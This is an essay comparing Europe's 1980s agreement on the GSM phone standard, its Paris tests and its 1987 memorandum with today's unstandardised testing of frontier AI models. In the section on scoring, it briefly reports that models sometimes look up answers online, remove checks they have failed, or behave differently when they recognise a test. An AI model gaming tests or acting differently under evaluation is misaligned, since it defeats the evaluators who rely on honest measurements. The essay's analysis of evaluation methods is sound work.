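# The GSM memorandum, the 3G split and shared evaluation standards for frontier AI

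## What standards do, and what it means to evaluate an AI model

GSM is a digital mobile phone system. A committee of European telephone administrations began to design it in 1982, and it later spread to most of the world. On 7 September 1987, operators from 13 European countries signed a memorandum promising to open GSM networks in 1991. A decade later, manufacturers, operators and governments tried to agree on one worldwide system for the third generation of mobile phones (3G). They ended up with several radio interfaces (sets of rules for how a phone and a base station exchange signals), and a phone built for one could not use another. The ITU, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio spectrum, recognised them all under a single name, IMT-2000.

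There is still no agreed way to test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers test their own models, government institutes test them again, and outside firms and academics run further tests with different questions, software and scoring rules. These groups could agree on shared standards, as the Europeans agreed on one radio system for GSM, or they could end up with several methods under one name, as happened with 3G. The outcome depends on which of the conditions behind GSM also hold for AI.

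The disagreements are large enough to matter. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. By the developer's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both sets of results may be accurate. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, which counts in its favour, though a US agency ranking a Chinese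 model is hardly disinterested.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, though this figure rests on a small share of the data and may not hold for the rest. The 98.2% figure is more worrying, because it means that almost every published score is unchecked.

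### Three kinds of standard

A standard describes what a product, process or interface must be like by giving a definition, a design, a procedure or a level of performance. The National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995) uses roughly this definition and lists seven functions of standards. According to *Background of Standards Strategy*, the economists David and Greenstein identified three in 1990: a standard can be a reference, a minimum level of quality, or a rule for how components fit together. A similar division suits both telephones and AI.

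Compatibility standards make parts work together. AAA batteries fit any radio that takes that size, whoever made it. Measurement standards let two laboratories get the same reading from the same thing. Drivers can compare petrol from two stations by octane number only because fuel raters use the same test. Performance or safety standards set a minimum, as the American rules on air bags and bumpers do.

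GSM was mainly a compatibility standard. A standard for AI evaluation would be a measurement standard, meant to ensure that two testers who examine the same model get the same number, within a stated error. It would not limit how capable or dangerous a model may be. Audit standards often do set requirements, such as a minimum level of protection against theft of the model.

This difference changes what each party gains by joining. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the choice of a compatibility standard as a game between two firms, each with a preferred design. If each uses its own design, each earns B. If they settle on one design, both earn C, and the firm whose design is chosen earns an extra D. Suppose B is 4, C is 10 and D is 5. The losing firm still gets 10 rather than 4, so both firms want a deal. The winner gets 15, so they will also fight over whose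 design to use. When D is close to zero, the firms can agree simply by meeting. Patents, a head start in manufacturing and an installed base (the equipment and customers already tied to an older technology) raise D.

The outcome of this game depends on whether C is larger than B. It clearly is for telephones, because a network is worth more to each user as others join it, and a phone that departs from the standard can't connect. It is less clear for measurement, because a developer that departs from a shared test still gets a score, possibly a flattering one, and may lose nothing by publishing it.

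### Who can make a standard stick

Sometimes buyers decide which standard wins. In the contest between the Blu-ray and HD-DVD video disc formats, Sony built a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation console, and the film studios helped to settle the outcome. Firms can also negotiate a standard in a committee, or a firm, customer or government that is powerful enough can impose one. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, modelled the choice between committee and market, and found that committees reach agreement more often but take longer than the market does.

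A second weakness of committees is that they usually cannot enforce their standards. Farrell and Simcoe point out that a committee's approval works largely as a signal that its members intend to adopt the standard. A regulator can break a deadlock, as the US Federal Communications Commission did when it coordinated the move from analogue to digital television. But officials may lack the technical knowledge, come under the influence of the firms they regulate, or tie a country to the wrong technology.

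People can also build converters instead of agreeing on a standard, and AI testing already has one. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, found 31 different formats for reporting results and wrote software that translates the output of three widely used testing programs into a common record, so the results can be read side by side. The software cannot restore settings that testers never wrote down, and Reuel and colleagues found at least one basic setting missing from 96.5% of the results they examined.

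A market standard prevails because makers and buyers choose it, while a mandated standard is required by a public authority, either directly or as a condition of a licence or market access. The same body can write both kinds. For example, NSF International, a private non-profit, develops drinking water standards that the US Environmental Protection Agency and state governments use.

Writing a standard, adopting it, mandating it and testing products against it are therefore separate tasks, and for GSM they fell largely to different bodies. CEPT, the conference of European postal and telephone administrations, ran the committee that began the specification, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) finished it. The operators promised in the memorandum to adopt it. The European Community came closest to mandating it, with a directive on the use of the 900 MHz radio band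 for GSM. *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (Hillebrand, 2007) dates the directive to 1987. Testing phones before sale, known as type approval, was a separate task.

That last act, checking that a product or organisation meets a standard, is called conformity assessment. It can be done by the manufacturer, which then declares the result, by a government inspector, or by an independent laboratory such as Underwriters Laboratories, whose "UL" mark appears on many household goods. The National Research Council judged that in many commercial and regulatory settings these checks matter at least as much as the standard itself.

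Consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a first draft of voluntary guidance in January 2026. In August NIST published another draft, which leans away from uniform tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a method for organisations to build assessments that suit their own purposes. The two drafts are compatible, since organisations can follow the same procedure without using the same test, but together they do not provide a common measure.

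### From a question to a score

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union cooperate on evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), their first joint guidance, covers the simplest case, in which software marks the answers. It deals mostly with tests of capability. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or tests of how the model tends to behave.

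For example, to test whether a model can answer science questions at graduate level, the tester first writes down what "graduate level" covers and why anyone wants to know. The tester then chooses a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with answers or a marking scheme. The benchmark should be hard enough that good models don't all score near the top, and ideally its questions were not in the model's training data.

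Next the tester decides how to word the questions, how many attempts to allow, how much reasoning the model may do and which tools it may use. The software, tools and instructions around the model are called the harness, and the effort to draw out the model's best performance is called elicitation. Elicitation is done by trial and error. If a tester adjusts the wording until the model does well and then reports the score on those same questions, the score partly reflects the adjustments. The Network's guidance therefore suggests setting aside a handful of questions for a first look, using 70 to 80% of the rest for adjustments and keeping 20 to 30% untouched for the final score.

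The harness can change a score more than a new model does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. The same paper reports that researchers present gains of 2 to 4 points as real advances. The harness also affects plain question-and-answer tests. Batzner and colleagues cite published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for an older model, LLaMA 65B, on the same benchmark, and attribute the difference to the harness.

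After the run, a person, a program or a second language model marks the answers. A program can compare each answer with a key. If a language model is the judge, the tester should check a sample of its verdicts against human ones. The method of marking can greatly affect the score. A program that accepts only a bare letter, for example, will mark a correct full sentence as wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) took identical model output on a cybersecurity benchmark and applied different published rules for extracting the answers. The scores differed by as much as 79.7 percentage points, though that is the worst case and doesn't show how large the difference usually is. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) gives a more typical measure, for tests that estimate how often a model gives unsafe answers. Changing the marker but not the questions produced a median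 standard deviation of 0.155 in the estimated rate, compared with 0.099 for changing the questions but not the marker.

Even calculating the final score involves a choice. Testers often count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on 30% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Both figures are correct, but 30% measures the model's reliability, while 83% measures what a user could get from it by trying five times.

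To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On its scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 has 999 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800, so Opus's odds are about three times as high. The eight-month lag is calculated from these estimates, so it depends on every earlier choice and on CAISI's decision to weight five subject areas equally.

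A careful tester also reports the margin of error, and reads the transcripts because models sometimes find the answers online or remove the checks that a program has failed. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### What an audit adds

In July 2026 the British and American institutes together assessed how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks, including how well it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an evaluation because it examines a model, whereas an audit examines the company.

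*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as independent verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. That information can include the model's inner workings, records of training and management decisions, and interviews with staff. The paper's main argument for such deep access is that a model can cause harm without being publicly released. Someone may steal it, or the company may use it carelessly in-house, and a test of the public product would miss both. The paper also grades audits by how much confidence each supports.

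The second half of their definition makes an audit partly a conformity assessment, which needs criteria to assess against. At present an auditor can use the company's own safety policy, any applicable regulation and industry practice. The measurements an audit relies on are not very reliable either. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in an early statement that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe.

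Demand for evaluation has outpaced the science. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about both the methods and the evaluators' independence. Access alone proves little, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) says. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what evaluators working inside a company would need. They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, that no payment depend on the findings, and that several organisations take part and say openly where they disagree.

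### Timeline

The telephone dates below come from Hillebrand and from *Our history* by GSMA, the trade association that grew out of the memorandum. 3GPP is the partnership of standards bodies that wrote the specification for W-CDMA, the 3G radio interface backed mainly by Europeans and Japanese. The date of the Network's guidance comes from UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

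| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1982 | CEPT sets up the GSM committee |
| February 1987 | Agreement on the basic parameters of GSM |
| September 1987 | Operators from 13 countries sign the memorandum |
| 1989 | ETSI takes over the GSM specification |
| 1991 | First GSM call, in Finland |
| 1998 | Decision on the basic parameters of Europe's 3G system; creation of 3GPP |
| 2001 | First W-CDMA network opens |
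| November 2024 | Launch of the International Network |
| July 2026 | The International Network completes its first guidance on evaluation |
| September 2026 | Open letter on evaluators inside AI companies |

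## How Europe chose one digital radio system, 1982 to 1987

In the early 1980s the larger European countries were each building or planning their own mobile network. The Nordic countries had shared a system called NMT since 1981. Britain then opened a network using a system called TACS, France opened Radiocom 2000, Germany opened C-Netz, and Italy used both TACS and a system of its own. Ericsson's *Power politics*, a chapter of the Swedish manufacturer's company history, dates these launches to 1985. All the networks were analogue, meaning they carried voice as a continuously varying radio signal. A phone built for one network did not work on the others.

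Small national markets kept equipment expensive. William Gosling of the British manufacturer Plessey told a conference in February 1987 that car phones cost on average five times as much in Europe as in the United States, Tech Monitor reported at the time. Gosling was arguing for a system that Plessey hoped to build, so the figure may be too high. Few people bought the phones. Western Europe had only 7.4 million users of analogue networks at the end of 1993, among more than 300 million inhabitants, according to *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication* (Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser, 2013).

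A world radio conference opened frequencies around 900 MHz to mobile phones in 1979, which gave Europe a band that all its countries could use. France and Britain were in a hurry and planned to fill it by 1985 with an analogue network adapted from NMT. In June 1982, a few days before a meeting on that plan, the Netherlands asked CEPT to start work on a common system for the 1990s. The Nordic countries backed the proposal. The Dutch argued that if nobody acted, incompatible networks would occupy the band and Europe would lose its last chance of a common system in the twentieth century.

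CEPT agreed and set aside 890–915 MHz for signals from phones and 935–960 MHz for signals to them. It also created a committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, or GSM, which first met in December 1982, chaired by Thomas Haug of the Swedish telephone administration. In *Elaboration of NMT and GSM Standards*, a history written from the committee's archives, Manninen (2002) argues that it took the Franco-British plan, which threatened to use up the band, to bring the other countries together, because the success of NMT had not been enough.

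### Who sat in the committee

Most members were state telephone monopolies. Philippe Dupuis, who led the French delegation, describes the typical operator of 1982 in *Operators’ cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (2007) as owned by the government, acting as its own regulator, and protective of the national equipment makers. Britain was the exception, sending its Department of Trade and Industry and two competing licensed operators.

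This made agreement easier. The administrations that chose the design could also clear the frequencies, approve the phones and order the networks. Each had its own territory, so they did not compete for customers, and all of them stood to gain from cheaper equipment and from phones that worked abroad. Manufacturers, who had the most to win or lose from the choice of design, could not join, but Ericsson's *ERA's proposal* reports that each delegation could bring two industrial experts to a meeting.

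Agreement was still not certain. A monopoly that protected its national supplier could still bring that supplier's interests into the discussions. CEPT also had a poor record. Haug (2007) recalls in *The Road To GSM* that its 26 member countries rarely reached unanimity and often ignored the standards they had agreed. Even some people inside the telephone administrations doubted that the project was realistic.

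In July 1983 France and Germany agreed to launch a joint analogue system at 900 MHz, which Dupuis describes as their manufacturers' attempt to keep out NMT and TACS. They evaluated five industrial proposals, found none good enough and cancelled the project in 1984. That November they told the GSM committee that they would adopt its system instead. Dupuis points out that because the two countries had refused to install NMT or TACS as a stopgap, their mobile markets and 900 MHz bands were still largely untouched when GSM arrived. This turned out to be useful, since it meant that two of the largest countries in Europe had little installed base to protect.

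France and Germany did have new investments to defend. They had paid for four digital prototypes, partly to give their own industries a head start. Italy joined the partnership in June 1985 and Britain in April 1986. The firms that took the money had to promise free licences to competent companies in all CEPT countries, and the committee later demanded a similar promise from everyone who submitted a radio design or a speech coder. When British Telecom delayed its promise on speech coding, the committee excluded it from that work. These promises reduced the winner's extra gain, the D in Farrell and Simcoe's game, although a firm whose design won would still know how to build it before its rivals did.

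### Sharing the radio band among callers

Frequency division, the simplest way to share a band, gives each call its own narrow frequency. Under time division, several calls take turns on the same frequency. GSM's radio channels are 200 kHz wide and carry eight calls each. Each frame lasts 4.615 milliseconds and is divided into eight slots of 0.577 milliseconds (Haug, 1994, *Overview of GSM*). A phone stores a little digitised speech, sends it as a burst in its slot, and waits while the other seven phones send theirs. The gaps are too short to hear. During them, the phone measures the signals of nearby base stations, and the network uses these measurements to determine when to pass the call to another station.

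The 25 MHz available in each direction has room for 124 such channels, which can carry 124 × 8 = 992 calls. Neighbouring cells (the areas that individual base stations cover) would interfere if they used the same frequencies, so each cell can carry only a share of those calls.

In slow frequency hopping, the phone and base station change frequency together after every frame, 217 times a second. Radio waves reflect off buildings, and at some spots the reflections cancel each other out at one frequency but not at another. A phone in a moving car soon leaves such a spot, but someone standing still may remain in it. With hopping, the bad frequency spoils only some of the bursts, and error correction can often repair the damage. Hopping also spreads interference from other calls more evenly, so no single call always has the most. Many delegations feared the complexity, so the committee made hopping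 optional for networks but required every phone to support it, which let operators switch it on later.

The rival design used much wider channels. Accounts disagree on its name, and Dupuis uses both "Wide Band CDMA" and "WB-TDMA" on a single slide. TDMA is time division, and CDMA is code division, in which callers transmit at the same time on the same frequency but with different codes. CW Journal's *Revealing the Hidden History of the UK’s Mobile Industry* also uses "CDMA", but it wrongly places the Madeira meeting in Madrid and is not a strong source.

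According to Manninen, the committee's papers class the design as wideband time division. Its leading version was CD900, which the German firm SEL developed and the Alcatel group promoted. As proposed in 1985, it put 60 calls on a 6 MHz channel and combined time slots with code spreading, which sends each bit as a longer coded pattern and explains the second label. But the delegates had to decide whether time division should use narrow or wide channels. CD900 is a different system from W-CDMA, the 3G radio interface of a decade later.

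### The Paris tests

As the four Franco-German prototypes neared completion, Germany proposed that the GSM committee evaluate them. The committee agreed and invited other candidates. According to Ericsson's *Tests in Paris*, the Nordic countries had not realised until then how serious the Franco-German effort was, and they entered four designs. These came from Ericsson, the Swedish telephone administration Televerket, the Finnish firm Mobira (part of Nokia) and Elab, a small Norwegian research laboratory. Six of the eight candidates used narrow channels and two used wide ones.

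The tests ran from mid-October 1986 to early January 1987 at the French telephone administration's laboratories near Paris, with a week for each candidate. A working party of the committee had fixed the method beforehand. Ericsson's *Eight contestants* explains that in each of several defined scenarios, the testers measured how much bandwidth a system needed per bit sent and how much interference it could withstand. From these two figures they calculated how much traffic the system could carry in a given band.

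Both figures matter, because a system that withstands more interference can reuse a frequency in a nearer cell. In the 1985 proposals, CD900 needed 6 MHz ÷ 60 = 100 kHz per call, but its designers expected to repeat each frequency in every third cell by using directional antennas. A narrowband design from Bosch and ANT needed only 25 kHz per call but could repeat a frequency only in every seventh cell. Providing one call in every cell would therefore take 3 × 100 = 300 kHz with CD900 and 7 × 25 = 175 kHz with the narrowband design. These were the designers' own figures, which is a good reason to hold a common test.

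The test conditions were less equal than the plan suggests. Sweden complained that some candidates had no chance to use the laboratory's fading simulator, which imitates how a signal varies as a phone moves, and asked to split the tests between several laboratories. The prototypes were also at very different stages of development. Televerket abandoned its original design at the end of October 1986, replaced it with a simpler one, and did not tell the committee how little the replacement had been tested. Its engineers were still working out the details on the bus to Paris. Elab asked to be tested last, which gave it seven extra weeks. It arrived with two small wooden crates, while the large companies had brought convoys of trucks. The Ericsson history calls Elab's engineer Torleiv Maseng the winner of the tests.

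The committee, however, had decided in June 1986 to choose between "broad avenues", meaning general methods of sharing the band, rather than pick a winning prototype. In 1985 it had required a digital system to be at least as good as analogue on six criteria and clearly better on at least one. During 1986 it added two criteria, risk and spectrum management (how easily a system fits into the frequencies that are free). The table below gives the working party's verdicts, as reproduced by Manninen, with the two cost criteria in one row.

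| Criterion | Digital or analogue | Frequency or time division | Narrowband or wideband time division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech quality | Comparable | Comparable | Comparable |
| Spectrum efficiency | Comparable | Comparable | Narrowband |
| Cost of network and of phones | Digital | Time division | Narrowband |
| Suitability for handheld phones | Digital | Time division | Narrowband |
| Flexibility for new services | Digital | Time division | Comparable |
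| Risk | Analogue | Frequency division | Narrowband |
| Spectrum management | Comparable | Frequency division | Narrowband |

With cost counted as two criteria, narrowband won on six of eight and lost on none. Without the two criteria added late, spectrum management and risk, it would still have led on four and tied on two. It looks suspicious that both additions favoured narrowband, but spectrum management was hardly a surprise, since the new system had been required to share the band with analogue networks from the start. Risk was more open to dispute. Britain had raised it in the autumn of 1986, and it was the only criterion whose interpretation delegations questioned.

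The radio measurements probably did less to separate the designs than this table implies. Tech Monitor reported before Madeira that both approaches had worked in an urban environment, with very similar performance. Costs and risks were estimates, but the problem with spectrum management was simple arithmetic, which Ericsson's *Wideband versus narrowband* sets out. In many countries analogue networks already occupied 10 of the 25 MHz in each direction. The wideband systems needed blocks of at least 5 MHz, so the remaining 15 MHz would provide at most three blocks to divide among old networks, new networks and competing operators. Wide channels were also wasteful in the countryside, where a base station built for dozens of calls would serve only a few callers. This mattered a great deal to the Nordic countries, which assumed that a network should cover the whole population.

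The tests did settle whether digital radio was good enough. As late as February 1986, speakers at a British conference had doubted that it was practical for mobile phones. After the Paris tests, nobody on the committee argued for analogue. Since wideband had shown no great advantage in performance, its supporters had little to justify its cost.

The committee chose a speech coder in much the same way. A speech coder turns a voice into as few bits as possible. Fixed networks used 64 kilobits per second for a call, far too much for mobile radio. Each country could put forward one design, and an Italian laboratory tested six of them in November and December 1986. Two failed, and none of the other four was best on every criterion, so the experts combined the four into two joint proposals. The committee then chose the German coder with a feature borrowed from the French one. This combined design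 needed 13 kilobits per second.

### Madeira and Bonn

The radio working party finished its report at the end of January 1987. France and Germany maintained that wideband met their requirements, so the party could not agree on a single recommendation and proposed refining both versions of time division. The full committee met in Funchal, Madeira, from 16 to 20 February and quickly agreed on digital radio and time division. Thirteen of the 15 administrations wanted narrowband channels, counting Ireland, for which Britain spoke. France and Germany held out, and CEPT's procedure called for unanimity.

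The French and German engineers did not dispute the evaluation. Haug remembers them more or less admitting that narrowband was better, and adding that they would lose their jobs if they went home and said the Nordic countries had won. This is only his recollection, and he was on the winning side. He also says that working-level staff in both countries preferred narrowband, while senior staff preferred wideband. Their governments had paid for the wideband work. Dupuis also describes a disagreement about method, since Alcatel was offering a finished and largely proprietary technology while the committee wanted to build a specification from work its members had shared.

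According to Ericsson's *Diplomacy required*, the British official Stephen Temple broke the deadlock by proposing that the committee adopt narrowband as a "working assumption" and work on the details without naming a winner. In the minutes, the committee asked France and Germany to reconsider "for the sake of European unity and the future of the GSM project". Tech Monitor reported that the draft specification included aspects of all six narrowband proposals, which gave the backers of each a reason to support it.

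Industrial interests then began to shift. On 24 and 25 February the German administration held a debate between two teams, one for each design, with its director-general as judge. Siemens, which had not entered the Paris tests, supported narrowband and brought Ericsson's engineers as experts. The two firms had secretly agreed that Ericsson would supply Siemens with thousands of base stations for the German network. On 17 March the German minister announced that Germany would adopt narrowband.

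France took longer to accept narrowband. Ericsson's *All agreed* blames Alcatel, whose head of mobile technology accepted defeat only after a seminar in Brussels on 7 and 8 April at which everyone else spoke for narrowband. Dupuis remembers the French and German administrations making every effort in those weeks to join the majority. Both accounts may be right, as an administration can change its mind before its supplier does. In return, the committee adopted the modulation (the way of putting bits onto the radio wave) that France preferred and a French change to the error correction. A Swedish engineer called these changes trivial, but Hillebrand and colleagues credit the new modulation with making room for more efficient error correction. Friedhelm Hillebrand was in the German delegation at Madeira, as the list of participants in 3GPP's *20 Years of GSM* (2007) shows.

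On 19 May 1987 ministers or their representatives signed an agreement in Bonn. According to the Ericsson history, 15 countries signed, but the Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987* bears four signatures, for Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The four countries declared that Europe should have a single standard and that their operators must offer commercial services on it by 1991. They also confirmed the choice of narrowband time division for the standard. France had frequency hopping added to the agreement, and Britain added a call for the memorandum that operators signed in September.

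The Paris results convinced the committee but not the French and German governments, which had paid for the losing design. They agreed only after three months of negotiation, a new commercial alliance and a few concessions. The other 13 countries were not neutral judges either. The Nordic engineers had wanted narrowband from the start because it would let them reuse their NMT infrastructure. But the test results left France and Germany without a technical argument, and it was hard for them to hold out for long against 13 neighbours on grounds of industrial policy alone.

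Accounts differ on how close Europe came to having two systems. Haug says the Madeira meeting at one point seemed likely to choose both. Manninen doubts the project was ever in real danger, because a draft of the memorandum was already up for discussion at Madeira and France had far more at stake in European integration than in one supplier's radio design. Manninen's argument about the final outcome is more persuasive, though a split could still have delayed the project by a year or more.

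### The European Commission's part

Dupuis says that the Commission of the European Communities "did not help much". It supported the idea of a single standard, but its experts doubted that the committee would ever agree and questioned whether digital radio was feasible.

Manninen is harsher about the Commission's role in the early years. In January 1985 the Commission pressed the committee to finish its specifications by the end of 1986, so that networks could open in 1988. The committee replied that this was impossible unless it picked an existing analogue system. A Community advisory group also drew up plans to move the work to a new body. Manninen believes the project would probably have failed if the Commission had got its way, because the only digital design remotely near ready was SEL's wideband system, which several countries would not have accepted. But the pressure also united the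 committee and hastened the creation of its permanent staff.

Dupuis was a member of the committee, and Manninen worked largely from its records and takes its side. Pelkmans, in *The GSM standard*, gives more weight to coordination among public and private bodies at several levels, which leaves the Community a larger role. There is also some evidence that pressure helped in 1987. After Madeira the other administrations gave France and Germany until 16 March to clarify their position, and Tech Monitor reported that the Commission would enforce a decision if they did not. Germany gave way on 17 March. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but the technical review and the Siemens deal would explain the German decision just as well. France missed the deadline by weeks, apparently without any penalty.

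The Community's formal measures came after the choice. The *Council Recommendation of 25 June 1987* (Council of the European Communities, 1987) called for a coordinated introduction of the new system, five weeks after ministers had settled its radio design in Bonn. The Commission's most useful contribution before then was probably indirect. Its plan for a single European market made two incompatible phone systems politically awkward, above all for France, one of the main champions of integration.

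## What the 1987 memorandum committed operators to, and why they kept to it

The ministers who met in Bonn in May 1987 agreed on a radio design and a launch year, but the operators would have to buy and run the networks. The operators promised to do so in the memorandum of 7 September. Stephen Temple, the British official who had suggested a way round the deadlock at Madeira, led the drafting. The memorandum was only eight pages long, according to *A spectrum of generations games*, a profile of Temple in the engineering magazine *Ingenia*.

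The memorandum was a voluntary agreement among operators, and an operator that broke its promise faced no legal penalty.

### Who signed

Published counts of the signatories range from 13 to 15, but they can be reconciled. GSMA's *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007) lists twelve countries that signed on 7 September, and Spain, which followed three days later. Each country had one signatory operator except Britain, which had two, Vodafone and Cellnet. That makes 13 operators on the first day and 14 with Spain. Manninen adds that Britain's Department of Trade and Industry also signed, which probably explains why GSMA gives the number of operators as 15. Temple (2007), in *GSM MOU*, gives 14, which is correct if only network operators count.

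Of the sixteen countries that took part in the GSM committee's work, Austria, Greece and Switzerland did not sign the memorandum at first. Hillebrand and colleagues report that the remaining western European operators joined before the end of the year. The turnout was a surprise because the aim had been to get at least a small group of operators to start together.

The memorandum took effect only when its signatories held 30 votes, and larger countries had more votes. France, Germany, Italy and Britain, the four countries behind the Bonn declaration, held 40 votes between them, so they could bring it into force on their own.

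### The terms

In Ericsson's company history, Temple summarizes the memorandum as two commitments by the operators, to build their next networks to the common standard and to open them in 1991. Manufacturers therefore knew that there would be a market and when it would start.

Manninen finds only a few other substantive obligations. Operators had to offer international roaming, so customers could use their own phones abroad. They had to build to the interfaces GSM defined, set up a permanent organisation and support work on the specification. Their networks had to meet only very broad objectives. Nobody defined the level of service required, so an operator could arguably keep its promise with a few base stations in the capital.

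The operators also agreed to coordinate the timing of buying equipment and bringing it into service. The memorandum's action plan divided the work into phases but left the dates open. The later timetable scheduled trial systems for 1989, a year of checks on different makers' equipment from March 1990, deliveries from March 1991 and a commercial opening in July 1991. Operators could skip the trial phases, so the opening was the main step they shared.

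Article 8 dealt with the choice of suppliers. Operators were to encourage a strong and competitive European manufacturing base, while respecting the GATT trade rules and finding "the most cost effective solution" for themselves. Manninen points out that these aims conflict. An operator could cite the article to justify either favouring a European supplier or accepting a cheaper American bid.

The operators promised to coordinate on numbering, call routing, new services and charges. Roaming made some of this coordination unavoidable. When a Danish customer makes a call in Italy, an Italian network carries it and has to recover the cost from the Danish operator, so both need compatible records and a rule for settling accounts. One early proposal would have based the charge on the number of cells the call passed through, but the operators eventually adapted the methods of the Nordic NMT network.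 They did not set common prices for customers. A participant quoted in Ericsson's *Shift of power* recalls that the group soon limited itself to supplying data that each operator could use to design its own tariffs.

The new organisation began meeting in the autumn of 1987. Its chair changed every six months, and Dupuis held the post for half of 1988. Expert groups handled billing, roaming, marketing and equipment approval. Most of the people involved also worked on the committee, which helps explain why the two bodies had no serious clashes.

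If an operator failed to open on time, the others could complain but do little else. The clearest case is Italy, one of the four Bonn countries. Its operator signed the memorandum, but its government did not allow a genuine commercial service until the spring of 1995.

### What the law required

On 25 June 1987, ten weeks before the memorandum, the Council of the European Communities adopted the binding Directive 87/372/EEC and the non-binding Recommendation 87/371/EEC. The Directive required member states to reserve at least 905–914 MHz and 950–959 MHz exclusively for GSM by 1 January 1991. That is 9 MHz in each direction, enough for about 45 of the 124 channels in the whole band. Member states also had to plan for opening the rest as demand grew, with no fixed deadline but an estimate that ten years would be realistic.

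The Directive aimed to reserve enough frequencies for the new service, according to a later report on it (European Commission, 1998). It did not oblige any operator to build a network. In the Recommendation, the Council of the European Communities asked for a coordinated introduction and encouraged the use of handheld phones, but governments could ignore the Recommendation.

The Directive did burden existing operators. Vodafone and Cellnet were still expanding their analogue networks when the British government held back the upper 10 MHz of the band in each direction. Engaging with Communications' *GSM (2nd Generation Mobiles)*, a history on a British website, calls the decision controversial. The government later released military frequencies to relieve congestion, especially around London. Without the reservation, analogue customers might well have filled the frequencies GSM needed.

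Licences were a third instrument. Temple says that governments in the European Union adopted the British model of two competing operators and explicitly tied it to GSM. A new entrant therefore had to build a GSM network. Existing operators could start their networks before their GSM licences were formalised. Britain formalised those of Vodafone and Cellnet only in July 1992, seven months after Vodafone had switched on its network.

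The law required governments to clear part of the band and new licensees to use GSM. The established operators' promise to open networks in 1991 came from signing the memorandum. Finland, Norway and Sweden did not belong to the Community, so the Directive did not bind them. CEPT's *ERC/DEC/(94)01* (1994) later covered the designation of GSM frequencies across a wider group of countries.

The Directive stayed in force long after GSM had become established. Its original purpose was to keep frequencies free for GSM among the analogue networks. Britain's last analogue network closed in May 2001, the year the first W-CDMA network opened. In March 2007 Temple listed 3G at 900 MHz among the features that manufacturers were adding to phones, but the Directive still reserved the frequencies for GSM. The European Parliament and the Council did not amend it to admit UMTS, the European 3G system based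 on W-CDMA, until 2009, through Directive 2009/114/EC.

By then the reservation was 22 years old. It still protected the many people with GSM phones from interference, but a rule against interference would have been enough for that. Reserving a band for one named technology keeps out its successors until legislators change the rule.

### Why a promise without penalties could work

The operators faced an assurance game, in which joining is profitable only if enough others join. Suppose building a GSM network costs an operator 60, and it gains 10 for every other operator that also builds one, because equipment becomes cheaper and customers can roam more widely. If n others build, its profit is 10n − 60. It breaks even if six others build and profits only if seven or more do.

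With 14 operators, this game has two stable outcomes. One is that nobody builds, because an operator that builds alone loses 60. The other is that everybody builds, because each operator then earns 10 × 13 − 60 = 70 and would earn nothing if it dropped out.

All 14 prefer the second outcome, but each will choose it only if it expects at least seven others to do the same. A joint signature creates that expectation. No penalty is needed, because once the others have joined, an operator that left would lose its own profit of 70. The 30-vote threshold also reassured operators, because no promise took effect until enough countries had made it.

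Signing the memorandum could do this only because France and Germany had settled their dispute over the design in the spring. In Temple's account, which fits the assurance game, the remaining task was for a critical mass of operators to remove the risk for one another by putting their joint buying power behind one standard and one launch window. Temple also calls this model "risk-free", which goes too far, because signing could not guarantee that the equipment would work or that customers would want it.

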